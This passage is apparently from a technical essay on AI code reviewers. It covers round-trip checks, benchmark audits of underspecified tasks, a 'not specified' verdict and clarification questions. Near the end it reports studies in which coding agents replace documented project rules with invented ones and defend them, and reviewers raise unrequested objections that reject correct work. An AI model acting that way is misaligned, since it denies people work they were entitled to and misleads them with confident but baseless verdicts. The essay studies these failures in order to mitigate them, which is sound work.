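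The combined score correctly judged roughly three quarters of the designs. Depending on which model wrote the code, it accepted 16% to 23% of the faulty designs and rejected 23% to 31% of the correct ones. The model that contributes to the score sees both the code and the real instruction, so these rates don't show how well blind reconstruction works alone. Xiong and colleagues also chose the passing score based on their own experiments, which may have made the results look better.

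A judge can instead check whether each clause in one text has a counterpart in the other. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) does this in Monty, a system that translates English statements about Java code into formal ones. One example is about inserting an element into a list. If the position is valid, the list should contain the new element at that position afterwards.

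One candidate translation required the position to be less than the length of the list, which excludes insertion at the end. The judge detected the difference and gave it a low score of 0.525. Another candidate crashed when the new element was null, Java's empty value, but the judge gave it a perfect score. In its English description, the element at that position "equals the inserted element", which was accurate but omitted how the code tested for equality. Monty caught the crash by running the formal statement on automatically generated inputs.

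On one of the test datasets, a fairly small model translated with 75% precision by itself and 91.6% as part of Monty. On another, its precision was 64% by itself and 85% as part of Monty. Monty combines the comparison of clauses with these tests and with questions to the programmer, so the improvement can't be attributed to the comparison alone.

### Writing the code again

Another approach is to give the description to a model that hasn't seen the code, ask it to write the program, and compare how the two programs behave. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness* (Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin, 2024) used this to compare coding models without new human-written tasks. A model described a piece of code in at most 128 characters. The researchers replaced the code with that description, had the same model fill the gap, and ran the project's tests. The share of attempts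 that pass is the model's round-trip correctness.

Some code is easy to guess from its surroundings, so a successful round trip doesn't prove that the description was good. The researchers therefore repeated the test with the uninformative comment "TODO: Implement." and subtracted the new pass rate from the original one. The difference, which they call forward lift, measures how much the description helped. For DeepSeekCoder 33B, the best model on one benchmark, round-trip correctness was 40.2% and forward lift was 30.4 points. For one small model, the lift was slightly negative. A description could also simply repeat the code, which would make the round trip perfect without giving the reviewer any new information.

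For reviewing code, the larger problem is that this round trip never uses the real instruction. If the describer accurately reports that a function removes the last element, the new function will probably remove the last element too, and the two programs will agree. Comparing texts and comparing behaviour therefore tend to fail in opposite cases:

| What the describer does with a fault | Comparing the description with the instruction | Comparing the old and new programs |
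|---|---|---|
| Reports it accurately | Exposes it | Probably misses it, because the new program repeats it |
| Leaves it out or repairs it | Misses it | May expose it, because the new program is likely to be correct |

A reviewer could use both comparisons, but the second would raise many false alarms if the descriptions were too brief. DeepSeekCoder's 40.2% came from functions that were correct to begin with, so about 60% of the rewritten versions failed tests that the originals passed. The 128-character limit and the model's age explain some of these failures. But a difference in behaviour may mean only that the description lacked a detail or the new program has its own bug.

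*Grounded Skill Synthesis from Code at Scale for Agentic Intelligence* (2026) describes a system that extracts reusable skills from public code. When code rebuilt from the written record differs too much from the original, another model determines whether the record was wrong or the rebuilding failed.

### Clover's six checks

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) had already combined several of these comparisons. It takes a Dafny program, its docstring and its formal annotations, which specify what the program requires and guarantees. It checks each pair in both directions, making six checks. In one, a verifier proves that the code meets the annotations. In the other five, GPT-4 rebuilds one item from another, and the system compares the result with the original. GPT-4 compares docstrings, the verifier compares annotations, and a script compares programs by running them on five inputs.

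The researchers wrote 60 short textbook programs and four faulty variants of each. The variant closest to a builder misreading its instruction has a correct docstring, but its code and annotations share a mistake. The table shows how each check did on the correct programs and on this variant, with one attempt per check.

| Check | Correct programs accepted, out of 60 | Faulty programs caught, out of 60 |
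|---|---|---|
| Prove that the code meets the annotations | 60 | 0 |
| Rebuild the code from the annotations | 53 | 33 |
| Rebuild the annotations from the docstring | 51 | 60 |
| Rebuild the docstring from the annotations | 60 | 42 |
| Rebuild the docstring from the code | 58 | 43 |
| Rebuild the code from the docstring | 49 | 58 |

Instruction reconstruction, which rebuilds the docstring from the code, missed 17 of the 60 faulty programs. Sun and colleagues found that when GPT-4 compared the two docstrings, it often overlooked information that one included and the other lacked, unless they directly contradicted each other. The reverse check, which generates new code from the docstring, missed only two faulty programs but rejected 11 correct ones, mostly because GPT-4 wrote invalid Dafny. Newer models should make fewer mistakes in Dafny.

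Clover accepts a program only if it passes all six checks. It accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs, or 52 when each check had ten chances to succeed, and rejected all 240 faulty variants in both cases. The combination worked much better than any single check because different checks caught different faults.

The faulty variants were artificial, but Clover also found real mistakes. Of 33 suitable programs in an existing dataset, it accepted 24, all of them correct, and rejected nine. Six of the rejected programs contained errors that the dataset's human creators had missed. However, Clover could only handle docstrings that determine exactly one correct output for every input, and most instructions for larger programs are less precise.

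### When every step agrees on the wrong meaning

A round trip can also start from the instruction. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, tested this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. A model turns a rule into a logical formula, translates the formula back into English, and then writes a second formula from that English. A program called a solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent.

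Suppose a rule requires drivers to signal for at least 100 feet before a turn, but the first formula requires more than 100 feet. The model accurately translates this as "more than 100 feet", and the second formula has the same mistake. The solver correctly proves that the two are equivalent, although a driver who signalled for exactly 100 feet would wrongly violate both.

Agreement is still some evidence of accuracy. The researchers used a separate language model to measure how far the English translation had drifted from the original rule. Rules that failed the solver's check had 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift as rules that passed. A failure may come from an error introduced after the first formula, so the system asks a model to find the first faulty step and repairs it. Claude Opus 4.6 found the faulty step reliably enough for these repairs to work better than the alternatives, but GPT-5.2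 did not.

Code review carries the same risk if the describer and the judge share the builder's misconception. A builder who thinks one bar is 20 psi sets the pump's 50-bar limit at 1,000 psi. If the describer makes the same conversion and writes "stops the pump above 50 bar", the description will match the instruction. The describer should copy numbers and units exactly as they appear in the code, and the judge should convert them with a calculator or a trusted software library, not from memory.

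## What a reviewer cannot catch when the task is underspecified

Suppose the pump controller's specification doesn't cover a broken pressure sensor. One builder writes a controller that shuts off the pump when the readings stop, and another writes one that keeps the pump running based on the last reading. Both programs meet every written requirement, so a reviewer who has only the specification has no grounds to reject either.

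The reviewer can still draw on general knowledge of what people want. Most customers would rather lose an hour of pumping than burst a tank, so the reviewer can reasonably object to the second controller. But if the pump also circulates cooling water, stopping it could be more dangerous, and a reviewer with only the text can't know whether it does.

Suppose two customers submit the same specification and receive the same program, which suits one of them but not the other. The reviewer receives identical input in both cases, so it rejects the program with the same probability, q. This is both its probability of catching the unhappy customer's defect and its probability of falsely rejecting the happy customer's program, so a stricter reviewer does both more often. Only a belief about which kind of customer is more common can justify the rejection. If 95% of customers would be unhappy with the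 program, rejecting it is right 95% of the time.

### A ceiling on recall

Defects fall into three groups according to what a reviewer needs in order to notice them:

| Defect | Pump example | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the specification | The pump keeps running above 50 bar | The specification and the code |
| Visible without the specification | The code mixes up bar and psi | The code and general competence |
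| Contradicts only unwritten intent | The pump keeps running when the sensor fails, but the customer wanted it to stop | The customer's wishes, from some other source |

Suppose a program has 20 defects, of which 9 contradict the specification, 6 are visible without it, and 5 contradict only unwritten intent. Unless the reviewer guesses, it can find at most 15 of the 20, a recall of 75%. A reviewer that finds 80% of those 15 finds 12 defects, so its overall recall is 60%.

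In general, if u is the share of defects that contradict only unwritten intent and r is the recall on all the others, then

overall recall = r × (1 − u)

A reviewer with 90% recall on the other defects would raise the overall figure from 60% to 67.5%. Keeping the old reviewer and writing down what the customer wants on three of the five missing points would reduce u from 25% to 10%, which would raise the overall figure to 72%.

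The boundary between the groups depends on what the reviewer knows, since a reviewer who knows the field can apply its published rules even if the task doesn't state them. But knowing the field doesn't reveal a customer's private agreements, which is why Farrag's document-only reviewers found almost none of the conflicts with those agreements.

### How often tasks leave something out

The best-known figures come from efforts to repair benchmarks. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that 93 software developers examined 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three rating each. They flagged 38.3% for underspecified descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. One task described a function that ignored a setting called `copy`, but the hidden test required a deprecation warning in the exact words that the project's developers had settled on in a discussion the agent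 never saw.

These percentages are on the high side, because OpenAI used the harshest of the three ratings for each task. It then released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that had passed this screening.

Some of the screened tasks were still underspecified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. In 18.8% of them, the tests checked for functionality that the description didn't mention. In one case, the tests covered three problems that the original developers had fixed in a mathematical function, but the description covered only one. Another 35.5% had tests that required particular implementation details. Counting other faults, 82 of the audited tasks (59.4%) were flawed, which is at least 16% of the 500 tasks in the benchmark. The rate for the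 whole benchmark is probably well below 59.4%, since OpenAI chose tasks that its model often failed.

Some models passed such tasks anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning shows it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. A reviewer could seem to overcome the limit the same way on a well-known public project, but this wouldn't help with a company's private code.

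OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. In an audit of 731 tasks, an automated pipeline with a researcher making the final judgment found faults in 27.4%, and experienced engineers found faults in 34.1%. Underspecified descriptions were one of four main kinds of fault, so they account for only part of these totals. The auditors tried to exclude gaps that a programmer could fill by studying nearby code.

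Tasks written from scratch can also be underspecified. *TestJack* (2026) classifies 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE (25.7%) as underspecified, although the benchmark's creators wrote and reviewed the descriptions themselves. It identifies ambiguity indirectly, counting a requirement as ambiguous if the description doesn't state it and most models that pass the official tests don't implement it.

Ordinary requests may be less well specified. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 100 real sessions between users and coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out something that later proved necessary. The project contained enough information to infer 52% of the useful requirements that users added later. A reviewer with access to the repository could in principle have raised those requirements in advance, but the rest had to come from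 the user.

These percentages give the share of tasks that have a gap, while u is the share of defects that result from gaps, so none of them can be used as u in the formula. A gap may also cause no defect, because the builder may fill it exactly as the customer would have wished.

### Reviewing the requirements

IV&V teams can catch such gaps through validation, because they compare the requirements with what the users need. A gap of this kind probably caused the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in December 1999. A review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory concluded in 2000 that the software had probably shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface. When the lander's legs unfolded, much higher up, the jolt could make the touchdown sensors briefly signal a landing. Engineers knew about these false signals and expected the software to ignore them, but the software requirements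 didn't describe them. The program would have stored the false signal and acted on it as soon as it started using the sensor data. The lander sent no data during its descent, so the board couldn't confirm this explanation.

A reviewer who compared the code with those software requirements could have approved it. The requirements left out information about the legs' behaviour that the engineers who had tested them knew. To find the fault, someone had to ask whether the requirements covered everything the sensors might do.

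Human programmers sometimes do this check informally by questioning a vague request. One software architect told Stolze and Strässle that models don't challenge a weak specification as an experienced engineer would. The architect estimated that the team now spends two thirds of its time refining specifications. Two other interviewees cautioned that a team can't write down every architectural assumption or convention in advance.

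### Translating requirements into logic

Part of auditing requirements can be automated. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, May 2026) presents VERIMED, which translates safety requirements into logic. A solver then looks for problems, such as requirements that can't all hold at once. Hall and Eiers tried it on 64 requirements for a hemodialysis machine, which cleans the blood of patients with kidney failure.

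To detect ambiguity, VERIMED has Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate each requirement five times. The solver then looks for a situation that one translation allows and another forbids. If it finds one, the requirement may have more than one reading. The solver found such situations for 12 of the 64 requirements. For example, one rule for detecting air in the blood applied to flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and another to "200 to 400 mL/min", so the translations disagreed about a flow of exactly 200.

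The solver also found two redundant requirements. One called for an alarm if the pressure in a vein fell below a limit, but another stated that the pressure always stays at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit. If both are taken literally, the alarm could never sound. An engineer would need to check whether the second statement described something the machine guarantees or something it is supposed to achieve.

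The solver found no contradictions, but a further test showed that this proves little about whether the requirements are correct. Hall and Eiers planted one fault at a time in the requirements, such as a wrong threshold or the opposite safety action, and all 64 faulty sets were still free of contradictions. VERIMED detected 63 of the faults, but only by comparing each altered requirement with the correct original, which a team doesn't have when its first draft is wrong.

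After a model rewrote the 12 ambiguous requirements, all the translations agreed. This shows that the new wording was clear, but it doesn't show that the wording matched what the hospital or manufacturer wanted. VERIMED shows the rewritten requirements to a person, which matters because the model may have resolved an ambiguity the wrong way. The ambiguity check also misses a requirement that every translation misreads in the same way, which is another form of common-mode failure. Nor can it detect that a requirement about a broken sensor is missing, because it only compares translations of requirements that someone wrote.

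### A third verdict

Besides "pass" and "fail", a reviewer needs a "not specified" verdict for gaps in the specification. This differs from the "insufficient evidence" verdict that some verifiers use, because the reviewer may know exactly what the code does but not whether the customer wants it.

A solver can determine exactly when this verdict applies. Let M be all the requirements in logical form, and let φ be a claim about the program, such as "the pump stops when the sensor fails". The solver checks whether M can hold together with φ, and whether it can hold together with the opposite of φ:

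| M with φ | M with the opposite of φ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | Impossible | Required |
| Impossible | Possible | Forbidden |
| Possible | Possible | Not specified |
| Impossible | Impossible | The requirements contradict each other |

Hall and Eiers use the check in the second column to test whether an answer follows from the requirements. Running both checks would give the third verdict, but someone still has to think to ask about the sensor.

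Systems that apply legal rules use similar verdicts. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026) describes one that marks each legal requirement as satisfied, with a quotation from the facts, or unaddressed. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), on appeals to a Polish tribunal, keeps "undecidable" separate from "unfounded" because an unfounded claim fails, while an undecidable one normally leads to a request for more information. Similarly, a code reviewer sends a violation back to the builder and a gap in the specification to the customer.

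A model may not report a gap in the specification even when that verdict is available. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found that models checking facts tended to declare a claim supported or refuted when they should have reported conflicting or insufficient evidence. A reviewer with the same tendency would pass or fail the broken-sensor code without mentioning the gap.

The third verdict can also appear too often, and the model may not be the cause. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise* (2026) examined 33 cases in which a system had wrongly or unhelpfully withheld a decision. The model itself had declined to decide in 15 of them, while in the other 18 a rule in the surrounding program had overridden the model's decision. Across ten models, such rules removed a correct verdict more than twice as often as they produced one. A team that adds a third verdict should therefore save the model's original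 answer as well as the final one. Both studies concern fact-checking, and the rates for code review could be different.

### Asking the requester

Asking the customer can fill gaps in the text, but coding agents often don't ask. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shortened 500 software issues to leave out important details. A second model played the user and answered questions using the full issue. When the prompt required agents to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the performance it achieved when given the full issue.

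When asking was optional, the wording of the prompt mattered a lot. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the shortened issues when it was simply told to ask if anything was unclear. When it was told that its success depended on having every detail, it failed to ask about 18% of them and asked unnecessarily about 3% of the full issues. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any of the optional prompts. These models are old. The cuts were more drastic than most real omissions, so the gaps should have been easy to notice.

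Reading a task description alone reveals few of its gaps. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each of 300 tasks. One task asked for the number of "quick pit stops" in a motor-racing database without defining "quick". On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. The drop was smallest for contradictions, since both conflicting statements were often in the text.

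This is a problem for a reviewer who has only the specification. However, Trinh and colleagues tested agents that were doing the work, and a reviewer has one advantage over them: the builder's choices can reveal gaps in the specification. If the finished query counts pit stops under 25 seconds, for example, the reviewer can see the number and ask where it came from.

Even when the agents had the database and could ask questions, they usually failed. Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 91% of the database tasks when it had all the information, but under 40% when it had to ask for what was missing. Not asking ordinarily does less harm than the benchmark suggests, because the researchers chose gaps that an agent couldn't fill by guessing, and an agent had to resolve every gap to pass.

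Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, measured how much a single round of questions recovers. One model asked the questions, a simulated user answered them, and a fixed coding agent then attempted 250 underspecified issues:

| Who asked | Issues solved | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
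| A small model trained to ask | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full issue | 41.6% | 0 |

The trained model recovered three quarters of the loss with about 40% fewer questions than GPT-5. Its training rewarded questions about useful information that a user could plausibly provide, such as error messages. When the researchers removed the reward for answerable questions, success fell to 24.4%. They attribute the drop to unanswerable questions cluttering the agent's input. That may be part of the reason, but GPT-5 Nano did better with a similar share of answerable questions.

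Real customers may recover less than these figures suggest. The simulated users could see the complete issue and always replied. A customer who has never thought about a broken sensor may need time to decide, or may later change their answer.

Customers also have limited patience, so the questions need filtering. *CONTRA* (2026) looks for questions whose answers would change what the program does, such as "Should the pump stop if the sensor fails?" "Who will maintain the pump?" probably wouldn't qualify. Under a limit of five questions, it had the best combination of precision and recall of the methods tested with all four coding agents. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) prompts the agent to consider whether the user would be happy with any valid option or probably has an unstated preference. The agent must ask only if its estimated uncertainty passes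 a threshold.

### When a reviewer invents requirements

A reviewer can also try to raise its recall by guessing. Suppose the program with 20 defects includes 40 choices that the specification left open, and the customer dislikes 5 of them. Without guessing, the reviewer reports 12 real defects and 3 false alarms, so its precision is 80%. If it also objects to 40% of the open choices at random, it catches on average 2 of the 5 that the customer dislikes and wrongly objects to 14 of the other 35. Recall rises from 60% to 70%, but precision falls to 45%.

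A reviewer with good general knowledge can guess with far fewer wrong objections. If the reviewer objected to only four of the open choices and was right about two, recall would again be 70%, but precision would be 74%. So it makes sense to object when nearly every customer would want the same thing, or when a wrong choice could injure someone.

Models don't reliably detect when their answers go beyond the text. Hall and Eiers gave Claude 65 situations involving the hemodialysis machine and asked which actions the requirements made mandatory. Only about half of its first answers followed from the requirements. The share reached 55.4% when Claude had up to five more attempts but no explanation of the error. Naming the violated requirements raised it to 80.0%, and adding a concrete situation in which the answer failed raised it to 98.5%. The study checked answers against VERIMED's own logical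 translation of the requirements, so an answer that matched a mistranslation would count as correct. Still, a reviewer that claims something is mandatory should have to cite the requirement.

An agent can also replace a project's real rules with ones it invents. Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks in which the instruction stated at most two of five requirements, and the agent could discover the rest from the project's code, records or behaviour. The eight strongest models had success rates 53 to 67 percentage points lower than with full instructions. In 25 of the 100 failures the researchers examined, the agent had replaced a rule documented in the project with its own and defended its version through later attempts. These agents were building rather than reviewing, but a reviewer that did the same would reject correct work with a confident explanation.

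The harm is greater if the invented rule becomes a test. In SWE-bench Verified, one test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the task description, so a builder can solve the problem and still fail. *TestJack* describes a subtler version in two DeepSWE tasks. An automatically written test failed every solution that had passed the official tests, only because it enforced one of two sensible readings of the task.

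A reviewer can avoid much of this harm by reporting an open choice as a question rather than a defect. For the pump, it could write: "The pump keeps running when the sensor fails, and no requirement covers this. Is that intended?" The customer can answer in a sentence, and the builder changes nothing until then.
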